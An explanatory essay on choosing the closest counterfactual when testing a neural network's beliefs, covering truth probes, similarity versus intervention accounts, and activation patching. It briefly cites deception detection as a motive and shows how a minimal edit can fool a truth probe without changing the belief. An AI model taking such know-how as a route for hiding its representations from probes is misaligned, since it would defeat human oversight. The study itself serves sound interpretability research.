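# Choosing the closest counterfactual when testing what a neural network believes

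## What a counterfactual test of belief asks

A counterfactual is a claim of the form "had A been the case, C would have been the case", and A is its antecedent. People use counterfactuals when they assign blame or explain an accident, and researchers use them to find out what a neural network believes. Researchers typically change some numbers inside the network that seem to mark a statement as true, then check whether its answers change as they would if its belief had changed. Most of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One motive is to detect deception, since a model that asserts a statement it represents as false poses a different problem from a model that is mistaken.

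A counterfactual question has a definite answer only if it is clear which alternative situation it describes. Suppose a network had treated "Paris is in France" as false. The prompt might have been different too, or it might have stayed the same while one internal number changed for no reason. The antecedent holds in many possible situations, and the usual approach is to rank them by how close they are to the actual one and consider the closest. This ranking is called a closeness ordering, and different orderings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

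### Activations and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is called attention, and then transforms each token's vector separately with its own small network. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

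An activation is the network's internal state at one layer and one position, represented as a vector. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

None of those numbers has a label. To find out whether an activation carries information about some property, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier separate from the network. For truth, they run the network on many statements whose truth they already know, record the activation h at the end of each statement, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that

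p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The network itself stays as it was. The vector w then picks out a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction. A probe has no access to the prompt, only to the activation, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to a brain scan from which someone tries to infer whether a person believes a claim.

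A truth probe may pick up only the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests for this with a classifier that uses only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier scored 0.50, or chance, on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, while probes on two sizes of the Llama-2 model scored 0.96 and 0.99. Those probes clearly picked up more than wording, but the result is not general. When training used "larger than" statements and testing used "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier scored 0.00, and the probes scored 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger.

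Even a probe with perfect accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activation, and the network may never use it. This limitation has been known for years, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an activation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. The survey therefore counts it as a misuse of probing to conclude from accuracy alone that a model uses a property.

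A network that counts objects in images shows how much the presence of information can differ from its use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained probes to read the count from the activations at the image patches that contain objects. They also replaced some of those activations with the corresponding ones from another image (an interchange intervention). In the final layers, the probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but the replacements no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but replacing the activation of a single object could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network takes its answer from a separate summary token, which no longer receives information from the objects by the final layers.

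Language models show the same gap. In one condition of an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly, which is 37 times the chance rate.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of smaller components. They ranked these once by how heavily a truth probe weights them and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to them. The tops of the two lists had only about 12% of their components in common. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped about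 1%. So a truth probe can be accurate even when most of what it uses has little effect on the model's answer. Finding out what the network uses requires asking how its answer would have changed if the activation had been different.

### What makes a representation a belief

Influencing the answer is not enough to make an internal representation a belief either, since a bug in the code can also influence an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

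*Accuracy* requires that the representation be mostly right on questions where the network should know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. It need not be right about free will or the economy in 2050. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should explain some of the network's success, and a representation that is wrong about easy facts explains none of it. But a representation can easily meet this requirement by accident, because on any usable list of statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested earlier probes that had scored above 80% on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

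*Coherence* concerns how the verdicts fit together. A network that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and its verdict on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should be consistent with its verdicts on the two halves. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe that separated true from false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, though, it systematically rated true negated statements as false and false ones as true. A state that registered only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe handled both forms well, so whether a researcher finds something coherent enough to call a belief can depend on the layer.

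*Uniformity* means that one representation, with one way of decoding it, works across subjects. If a direction marks truth for statements about cities, it should also do so for statements about numbers. The evidence is mixed at best. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable early in the network for simple facts about cities but much later for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as the most pragmatic of their conditions. A theory that predicted where in the network to look for each kind of statement could restore uniformity, even if no single direction worked for all of them.

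Finally, the network must *use* the representation as an agent uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user about to go out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the recommendation should get worse in a sensible way, perhaps shifting to the newspaper. This is the hardest condition to check, because a belief's effect on behaviour depends on other factors. The same belief may lead an honest model and a deceptive one to give opposite answers.

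Many things carry information without meeting these conditions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that people can learn about the world from a dictionary and about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. They also question whether models trained only to predict text have beliefs, because a belief is defective simply for being false, whereas a false state in such a model is defective only if it leads to worse predictions. They argue that training that rewards truthful answers could make falsity itself a defect in some states.

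Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, the belief must also be true and the believer must have justification for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, philosophers since Bertrand Russell have added that a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. The belief and the fact must be linked, and not by accident. One proposed link is counterfactual: if the fact had been different, the belief would have been different too.

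All of this assumes that a belief is something inside the network, which many philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines whatever is in his head. Dispositionalists explain this by saying that belief consists in a pattern of actual and possible behaviour, and that the internal structure is incidental.

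Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a related idea by asking each model 16 differently worded questions about the same uncertain event, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They tried to account for all the answers with a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, they could infer this number from some of the answers and use it to rank the remaining ones correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a system could fit a description in terms of beliefs without having any easily accessible representation that matches it.

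Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They argue for looking inside on practical grounds, because a language model's behaviour is limited, while researchers can inspect and change every number in the model. But the account of belief still affects what a test shows. If belief is a pattern of behaviour, changing one activation changes a belief only when the whole pattern shifts with it, so one altered answer is little evidence that the belief has changed.

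Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers set by training. Tests on activations therefore concern occurrent attitudes. Chalmers also suggests a looser notion of attitude that does not require a mind, so researchers can run such tests without first settling whether language models have minds.

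### Use and sensitivity

Two different counterfactuals are called tests of belief, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a network represents "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true.

The use question is whether the network would have answered or acted otherwise had it believed otherwise. Had it represented the statement as false, would it still have told a user to go to Canberra to visit the Australian parliament? This is a question about cause and effect inside the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general connection with a girl named Suzy and a window: Suzy's throw broke it, and if she had not thrown the rock it would not have shattered. (Philosophers now generally agree that causation is not simply the same thing as a counterfactual of this sort.)

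The sensitivity question is whether the network would have believed otherwise if the fact had been different. For example, if Australia had kept its seat of government in Melbourne, where parliament met until 1927, would the network have represented the statement about Canberra as false? The antecedent describes a change in the world, which would affect the network's belief mainly through the text developers trained it on.

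A network can pass one test and fail the other. Its representation might be sensitive to the facts but go unused, like the count in the final layers of Huang and Chang's network. Or a developer might train a model to treat Canberra as Australia's capital even if other texts name a different city, and the resulting state might determine every answer the model gives about Australian politics. The model would then be using the belief, but it would have held the same belief if the capital had been Melbourne.

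### The dilemma

Both questions run into an old problem about determinism. In a deterministic system, the starting conditions and the rules fix everything that happens. A trained network comes close to this. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, all the operations in a language model's forward pass, the computation that runs from prompt to output, are deterministic. Users still get different answers to the same prompt, partly because most systems pick the next token at random according to its probability. A less obvious cause, which the programmer Willison (2025) highlights in quoting the same work, is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with how busy the server is. These influences come from outside the computation and, together with the prompt, make up its background conditions. If the question extends to how the network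 came to be as it is, the background conditions also include the training data.

A network computes an activation h from background conditions u, so h = f(u), where f is the computation. If the activation had been a different value, h′, then either some step of the computation would not have run as usual or the background conditions would have been different. This is because the usual computation on the same background conditions always produces h.

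von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, state the dilemma for the world at large, where the steps are laws of nature. By their account most philosophers have followed David Lewis in accepting a small violation of law, a "small miracle", just big enough to bring about the antecedent. A smaller group, including Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer, keeps the laws intact and supposes a slightly different past. Others think that each reading suits different questions, and psychologists have found that ordinary people switch between the two depending on context.

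There are three main ways to choose the closest counterfactual for a neural network. On the similarity account, we choose the alternative that differs least from the actual case overall, weighing broken steps in the computation against changes in particular values. On the intervention account, we set the activation to its new value directly, cutting it off from its usual causes and leaving everything upstream as it was. On the backtracking account, we let every step run as usual and change the background conditions until they produce the new activation.

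### A small network to test them on

A toy case adapted from von Kügelgen and colleagues lets us measure the differences. A prompt has three parts, and each part gives a very small network one number. These numbers, u_X = 1, u_Y = 1 and u_Z = −1, are the background conditions. The network computes an early feature X, then a feature Y that stands for the belief, then an output score Z.

| Quantity | Role | Rule | Actual value |
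|---|---|---|---|
| X | early feature | X = u_X | 1 |
| Y | belief feature | Y = X + u_Y | 2 |
| Z | output score | Z = X + Y + u_Z | 2 |

X affects the output in two ways. It helps to determine Y, which feeds into Z, and it also enters the rule for Z on its own. The second path may look like an artificial complication, but real language models have it too. Each layer of such a model adds its result to the vector it received and does not replace that vector, an arrangement that goes by the name of residual connections. Barez and colleagues write out the sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation after layer ℓ is

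h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the vector that entered the first layer. A feature that an early layer writes into this running total can therefore reach the late layers directly, without passing through whatever belief the middle layers compute from it. Someone who alters the belief has not thereby altered the early feature, and the output may depend on both.

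Suppose we ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. The actual values and the rules do not determine the answer, because Y = 3 conflicts with the rule for Y unless X or u_Y also changes. Depending on the account, the answer can be anywhere from 2, which leaves the output unchanged, to 4, which doubles it.

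## Similarity: change as little as possible overall

On the similarity account, we find what Z would have been by comparing whole alternatives and choosing the one that differs least from the actual case. Philosophers developed this account in the late 1960s for ordinary "if" sentences. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) imagined someone taking a true-or-false opinion survey during the Vietnam War, who must judge the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if China enters the conflict. He advised adding the antecedent to one's beliefs hypothetically, adjusting the other beliefs as far as consistency requires, and then checking whether the rest of the statement is true.

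This is a recipe for deciding what to believe. To get conditions for truth, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. A selection function f takes an antecedent A and the actual world w and returns the world where A is true and which otherwise differs minimally from w. Writing A > C for "had A been the case, C would have been the case", the rule is

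A > C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w).

If A is already true, the function returns the actual world, since nothing resembles that world more than it resembles itself. Stalnaker also required all the selections to fit a single ranking of worlds, but let context determine the ranking.

David Lewis published a more general version in 1973, which does not assume that there is one closest world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) presents it, A > C is true if and only if

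- there is no possible world where A is true, or
- some world where A and C are both true is closer than any world where A is true and C is false.

The added generality matters for activations because they vary continuously. Suppose a probe's output changes only when some number exceeds 1. Then no activation past the boundary is the nearest, since 1.01 is nearer than 1.1 and 1.001 is nearer still. Lewis's clause can still determine whether the counterfactual is true. Two activations may also be equally near. If the network outputs "yes" from one and "no" from the other, it is not true that it would have output "yes", nor that it would have output "no". Lewis took the same view of a coin toss, according to *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (2022).

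Both versions explain why adding to an antecedent can make a true counterfactual false. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had soaked it overnight and then struck it, it would not have lit. The inference from A > C to (A and B) > C, called antecedent strengthening, fails because the closest world where A and B are both true may be farther from the actual world than the closest world where A is true, and C may be false in that farther world. So if changing one belief alters a network's answer, a researcher cannot conclude that changing both that belief and a second one would also alter it.

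Not everyone agrees that the inference fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view on which a counterfactual is true only if C holds in every relevant world where A holds. Its defenders say mentioning the soaked match changes which worlds are relevant. They must then explain which worlds become relevant, and some appeal to similarity to do so.

### Nixon's button

In 1973 Lewis took closeness to be the ordinary notion of overall similarity, applied to worlds. Two years later Kit Fine objected with an example in which President Nixon has a button that would start a nuclear attack, and never presses it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses the button and some small fault stops the attack is much more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. So if closeness is ordinary similarity, the closest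 world where he presses the button has no holocaust, and the counterfactual is false.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, accepted that Fine's counterfactual is true and concluded that closeness is not ordinary similarity. He assumed deterministic laws and a working button, and compared four kinds of world.

| What happens | Match with actual history | Violations of actual law |
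|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the missiles fly | Perfect until just before the press | One small |
| Nixon presses the button and nothing ever breaks a law | Never perfect, even in the remote past | None |
| The extra neurons fire, and then the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Perfect until just before the press, approximate afterwards | Two small |
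| The extra neurons fire, and then the signal and every trace of the press vanish | Perfect except around the time of the press | One small, one very large |

Two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws and match at one time match at all times, so the lawful world differs from ours throughout its past. In the world where only the signal vanishes, Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, the click is still on a tape, and the wire is slightly warmer than if he had not pressed the button.

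For Fine's counterfactual to be true, the world with the extra neurons and the missiles has to be the closest of these. Its one inconspicuous violation of law is the small miracle, and Lewis worked out a ranking that puts this world first:

1. Most importantly, avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
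3. Next, avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of fact, however much the facts matter to us.

The vanishing signal requires an extra small miracle (priority 3) and gains only approximate similarity (priority 4), so it makes the world more distant.

A case from Sidney Morgenbesser is a problem for the lowest priority. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet. That judgement assumes the same toss result, although the toss came after the two histories diverged. Lewis said he did not know why such cases come out differently from others. The same issue arises when a language model picks its next word at random. A researcher who asks what the model would have answered with a different belief has to decide whether to keep the same random draw.

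### The ranking applied to the small network

On the actual prompt, the small network computes Y = X + 1 = 2 and Z = X + Y − 1 = 2. We want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3.

Keeping as many facts as possible means changing only Y, so Z stays at 2. This breaks two rules, because Y should have been 2, and with Y at 3 the output should have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Holding Z at 2 is like making Nixon's signal vanish in the wire.

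Lewis's ranking, applied as in his Nixon example, gives Z = 3. One small miracle raises Y to 3, X and the background conditions match the actual case perfectly, and the last step follows its usual rule.

In Nixon's case, no second small miracle could restore a perfect match, because pressing the button leaves too many varied traces. But in the small network the output is the only trace, so breaking one more rule restores the match exactly. Since perfect match ranks above avoiding small miracles, the ranking, read literally, favours Z = 2, unless two broken rules in such a small network count as a widespread violation. Lewis saw that very simple worlds are an exception, and gave the example of a world containing a single atom. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that the problem also affects many ordinary cases that involve irreversible processes.

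Language models can be like the single atom in this respect, despite their size. If researchers change the activation at the last token of a prompt and then reset that one vector a layer later, the model's next-token probabilities are exactly what they would have been without the change. To get Z = 3 reliably, a defender of the similarity account has to add that the later steps run as usual. With that addition, the account comes close to intervention, and for some orderings the two are formally equivalent.

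A similarity measure can also compare rules and facts without ranking one above the other. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts one state as at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every causal rule that the other keeps and matches the actual state on every fact that the other matches. In the paper's example, pressing key 3 makes a video game character jump. If the player had pressed key 3, the character *might* have jumped, because a state where the rule fails and the character stands still is also among the closest. It *would* have jumped only if we also suppose that the rule still held.

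Adapted to the small network, this ordering leaves Z = 2 (two broken rules), Z = 3 (one broken rule) and Z = 4 (no broken rules, but a different prompt) all among the closest alternatives. A definite answer requires weighing broken rules against changed facts, and it depends on how they are weighed.

### The nearest activation that flips the probe

For a real network, the similarity account becomes a calculation. The possible worlds are alternative activations. The antecedent "the network treats this statement as false" becomes "the probe reads this statement as false", and closeness becomes a distance d between the actual activation h and the altered one, h′. For a linear probe with weights w and constant b, the verdict changes where w·h′ + b = 0, so the task is to

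minimise d(h, h′) subject to w·h′ + b = 0.

The later layers then run as usual on h′.

The most familiar distance is Euclidean, the length of a straight line. With it, the solution is

h′ = h − [(w·h + b) / (w·w)] w.

This moves the activation straight along the probe's own direction and changes nothing at right angles to it.

Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how features vary together. Researchers run the network on many prompts and compute the covariance matrix Σ of its activations. The squared distance is

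d² = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − h),

so a change of a given size counts as small if activations often vary that way and as large if they rarely do. The solution becomes

h′ = h − [(w·h + b) / (w·Σw)] Σw.

An example with two features shows the difference. Suppose h₁ represents how strongly a network treats "the museum is open today" as true, and h₂ does the same for "the museum's café is open today". Across prompts, each feature has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9 because the two claims are usually true or false together. The actual state is (0, 0), and the museum probe's output changes from "false" to "true" at h₁ = 1.

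| Altered state | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | about 5.26 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.81 | 1 |

The closest state by Euclidean distance is (1, 0), where the museum feature rises and the café feature doesn't change. The closest by Mahalanobis distance is (1, 0.9), where 0.9 is the value a linear regression on the same prompts would predict for the café feature when the museum feature rises by 1.

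Suppose that a second probe classifies the café as open when h₂ is above 0.8, and that the network uses this feature to answer questions about lunch. If researchers use Euclidean distance, the network believes that the museum is open and its café closed, and its answer about lunch stays the same. If they use Mahalanobis distance, both beliefs change and so does the answer. One team could report that the belief about the museum has no effect on what the network tells users about lunch, and another that it has a large effect. Their results would differ because the choice of metric determines whether the belief about the café also changes.

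Euclidean distance depends on the choice of coordinates. We could describe the same activations by h₁ and (h₂ − 0.9h₁)/√0.19, where the second number measures how far the café feature departs from what the museum feature predicts. In those coordinates, the squared Euclidean distance to the state we called (1, 0) is 5.26. Mahalanobis distance is the same in both coordinate systems, but it depends on the prompts used to estimate the covariance. If researchers had used only prompts about museums whose cafés keep separate hours, the covariance might have been near zero, and (1, 0) would then have been the closest state under both metrics. Mahalanobis distance also uses the same covariance matrix everywhere, which describes natural activations only roughly if they lie along a curved surface.

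### Changing how a model parses a sentence

An early version of this approach concerned grammar rather than truth. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, studied two versions of BERT, a language model from Google. One fills in missing words, and the other was trained further to answer questions by marking the relevant part of a passage. Probes could recover the grammatical structure of a sentence from the activations of both, but it was unclear whether the models used it.

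Test sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" were ambiguous, because the blank can be "was" or "were". With "were", the woman saw the boy and the dog; with "was", she saw the boy, and the dog was falling. Tucker and colleagues took the activations for such a sentence and chose one of the two structures. They then adjusted the activations by gradient descent, in many small steps that each bring the probe's reading closer to the chosen structure. They stopped when the reading had not improved for 5,000 steps in a row, and fed the result, which they called a counterfactual embedding, into the remaining layers. An earlier method, amnesic probing, had removed the information a probe relies on, which shows whether a model uses it. Replacing one structure with another can also show how the model uses it.

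This method starts from the actual activations, but it does not penalise distance, and it continues after the probe's classification changes for as long as the reading improves. It is therefore not strictly a search for the nearest state.

In the model that fills in missing words, the edits had the expected effect when they used probes for the distance between words in the grammatical tree. With the best of these probes, imposing the plural structure raised the probability of plural verbs at layers 6 to 14, among others. Edits that used a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect, although that probe had also performed well. In the question-answering model, no probe produced consistent effects, and the layer edited mattered more than the structure imposed. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the grammatical information that the probes detect, but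 say they cannot prove it.

Interchange interventions and steering vectors have since become more common than searches of this kind. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to activations, often the difference between the mean activations of two groups, such as true and false statements. For linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear probe, w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the two means and Σ is now the covariance within the groups. Then Σw = m₁ − m₀, so the nearest flipping state by Mahalanobis distance lies exactly along the steering vector. Steering with a difference of means therefore in effect chooses Mahalanobis distance as the metric.

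### Fooling the probe

A more basic worry is that the nearest state that flips the probe's output may leave the network's belief unchanged. The probe is only a tool for detecting the belief, and a search for the smallest change that flips its output may find a flaw in the probe. Adversarial images exploit a similar flaw in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to notice.

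Suppose an activation contains a feature r, which later layers use as the belief, and a leftover feature s, which usually agrees with r but which no later layer uses. The probe computes r + 3s and classifies the statement as true when the sum is positive. If r = 1 and s = 1, the sum is 4. By Euclidean distance, the nearest state on the boundary is r = 0.6, s = −0.2. Most of the change is in s, because the probe gives it more weight. If the later layers treat the statement as true whenever r is positive, the network still believes it. The small overlap that Tiwari and colleagues found in Gemma-2 suggests that actual probes can be like this.

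Tucker and colleagues noted that their edits resemble adversarial attacks but differ in two ways. They were looking for edits that change the model's output as well as the probe's, and because their sentences were ambiguous, each edit moved the activations towards a legitimate interpretation rather than an error. They added that an edit that changes only the probe's output is still informative, because it shows that the probe and the model rely on different things.

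These replies support the positive results better than the negative ones. When an edit changes the output in the predicted direction, it has clearly changed something the model uses. When it does not, the model may not use grammatical structure, or the edit may have changed the probe's output but left the structure intact. Tucker and colleagues checked that the edited activations of the question-answering model contained the intended structure, but they checked with the probe itself, so an edit that changed only the probe's output would have passed. Their better evidence is that the same method worked on the other model.

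Changing the metric helps somewhat. If r and s have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, as in the museum example, the nearest state by Mahalanobis distance is about r = 0.04, s = −0.01. The real belief has now moved almost all the way with the leftover feature, and a slightly stronger edit would flip both. But this works only because the metric moves correlated features together, which is also why the belief about the café changed along with the belief about the museum. A researcher who uses covariance to avoid fooling the probe is therefore less able to tell which belief caused the change in behaviour.

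A defender of the similarity account can reply that the relevant counterfactual is the nearest state in which the network *believes* otherwise, not the nearest one in which "the probe reads false". That is correct in principle, but to find such a state researchers need a better test for belief than the probe, and they were trying to develop such a test in the first place.

### Who chooses the weights?

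*Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* notes that Stalnaker and Lewis are often criticized for leaving similarity vague. It proposes measuring the distance between worlds by algorithmic complexity, which is based on the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Other critics doubt that overall similarity makes sense at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Michael Morreau that adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow showed that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Morreau argues that combining many respects of similarity into a single ranking of worlds faces a parallel difficulty.

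Lewis considered the vagueness of similarity a virtue, because counterfactuals are vague too. If Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? The right answer is the atom bomb in a conversation about his ruthlessness, and catapults in one about the weapons he knew. The purpose of the question determines how much each kind of similarity counts.

The same reply fits the museum example. Someone who wants to know what effect the belief about the museum has on its own should keep the café feature fixed, which favours (1, 0). Someone who wants to predict how the network would behave if a user convinced it that the museum was open should let the café feature follow, which favours (1, 0.9). Each question has a definite answer. I think this reply is good but incomplete.

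Lewis could adjust his similarity weights until they gave the right answer about Nixon, because he already knew what that answer was. Researchers who study a network usually don't know what it would have done, which is why they run the experiment. They need to state their purpose, and the metric that goes with it, before they see the results. Otherwise they can choose the metric that supports the conclusion they prefer.

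Another way to order the alternatives is by how complicated they would be to bring about. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, ask which real actions should count as changing one variable in a causal model. Suppose a study pays sedentary people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and some of them also start exercising rigorously to offset the harm. The results no longer isolate the effect of smoking. Holding everything else fixed is impossible, since smokers take breaks and carry lighters. But smoking plus an exercise programme is clearly not the simplest way to take up smoking, so on this proposal it does not count as an intervention on smoking.

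Simplicity also needs a measure, and the choice of measure can decide whether a causal model passes the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions carry a reward of +1 and the middle one carries −1. A causal model predicts that going left brings +1 with probability 2/3. If less specific actions count as simpler, the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random, and the prediction is correct. If actions with fewer steps count as simpler, the simplest way is to go to the middle position, which is the nearest. The reward is then always −1, and the model is wrong.

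Edits to a network's beliefs raise the same problem. Replacing "open" with "closed" in a prompt is simple if we count the characters typed, but it may alter thousands of numbers at every layer. Adding a vector at one layer is simple if we count the computation steps it overrides, but there may be no prompt with the same effect. Jørgensen and colleagues require the measure of complexity to come from outside the causal model under test, because otherwise the test would be circular. Both ways of counting meet that requirement.

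## Intervention: set the state and leave its causes alone

The intervention account does not need a measure of overall closeness. Researchers overwrite the activation and let the later layers run. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop the underlying theory, which statisticians, psychologists and philosophers of science now also use.

The theory describes a system by a structural causal model. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, divide the variables of such a model into two kinds. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, which are the background conditions. Equations determine the endogenous variables, with one equation for each. If no variable depends on itself, even by a roundabout route, the background conditions fix the value of everything else. The small network already has this form. Its exogenous variables are u_X,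 u_Y and u_Z, and its equations are

X = u_X,  Y = X + u_Y,  Z = X + Y + u_Z.

An intervention, written do(Y = 3), replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Each equation in a causal model runs in one direction, so changing Y can change Z but not X, even though in ordinary algebra we could use the second equation to work out X from Y.

Pearl evaluates a counterfactual about a particular case in three steps.

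1. *Abduction:* infer the background conditions from what actually happened. The network computed X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so u_X = 1, u_Y = 2 − 1 = 1 and u_Z = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1.
2. *Action:* replace the equation for Y with Y = 3.
3. *Prediction:* run the altered model with the background conditions from the first step. This gives X = 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

So if Y had been 3, Z would have been 3, and X would still have been 1.

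Abduction ties the answer to one case. Without it, an intervention only supports claims about averages. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the difference with refusals. Suppose a user has tricked a model into complying with a harmful request. Researchers edit the model's activations on many other prompts and find that it refuses more often. They have learned about the edit's average effect on those prompts, but not whether it would have made the model refuse this one. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a raw activation, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with the edit and check the answer. The worry is more reasonable when the antecedent concerns a belief and nobody has settled which activations amount to having it.

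### What counts as an intervention

Not every way of changing a state tells us what the state does. The philosopher James Woodward (2003) gave conditions that a manipulation I must meet to count as an intervention on a state S with respect to an output O:

- I causes S to take its new value.
- I overrides the usual causes of S, so that S depends on I alone.
- I affects O, if at all, only through S.
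- I is statistically independent of any other cause of O that acts by a route bypassing S.

A drug trial violates the last condition if the healthier patients choose to take the drug. It violates the third if patients on the drug also get a daily visit from a nurse, since the visits may help them whatever the drug does.

When researchers overwrite an activation, the first two conditions hold automatically, and the last holds if they choose their edits without regard to anything else that affects the answer. The third is harder to meet. If an edit meant to change only the belief that the museum is open also changes the café feature, that feature can affect the answer about lunch separately from the belief.

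An edit that meets the conditions separates the effect of a state from the effects of whatever produced it. In the small network, X affects the output Z both directly and through Y. If researchers only observe the network on prompts where u_X varies and the rest stays fixed, they see Z rise by 2 whenever Y rises by 1, because X has risen too. They might conclude that the belief has twice its real influence. Setting Y 1 higher while leaving X unchanged raises Z by only 1. Similarly, a prompt that mentions a conspiracy theory might change what a language model represents as true and also, separately, make its answers more guarded, so comparing prompts would mix the two effects.

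The other advantage is that researchers can always make the antecedent true. They don't have to find a prompt that would produce the new activation, because the software accepts any vector of the right length, even one the unmodified network could never produce. The intervention account also settles the case that was a problem for the similarity account. It allows only the rule for Y to fail, so Z cannot stay at 2.

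### Swapping states between runs

A researcher who wants to change an activation still has to choose its new value. An interchange intervention takes it from another run of the same network. The researcher picks a base prompt b and a source prompt s. If f is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and g is the rest, then

h_b = f(b),  h_s = f(s),  output = g(h′),

where h′ is h_b with some of its numbers replaced by the corresponding numbers from h_s. The technique also goes by the name of activation patching.

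In the small network, a source prompt with u_X = 2 and the other two conditions unchanged gives Y = 3 and Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Copying only Y into the base run gives Z = 3. This is 1 lower because X, which also affects Z directly, keeps its base value.

Language models rarely keep a concept in a few separate numbers, so researchers look for a direction, or a subspace made up of several directions, that carries it. If P projects vectors onto that subspace, the swap becomes

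h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

The altered activation matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else.

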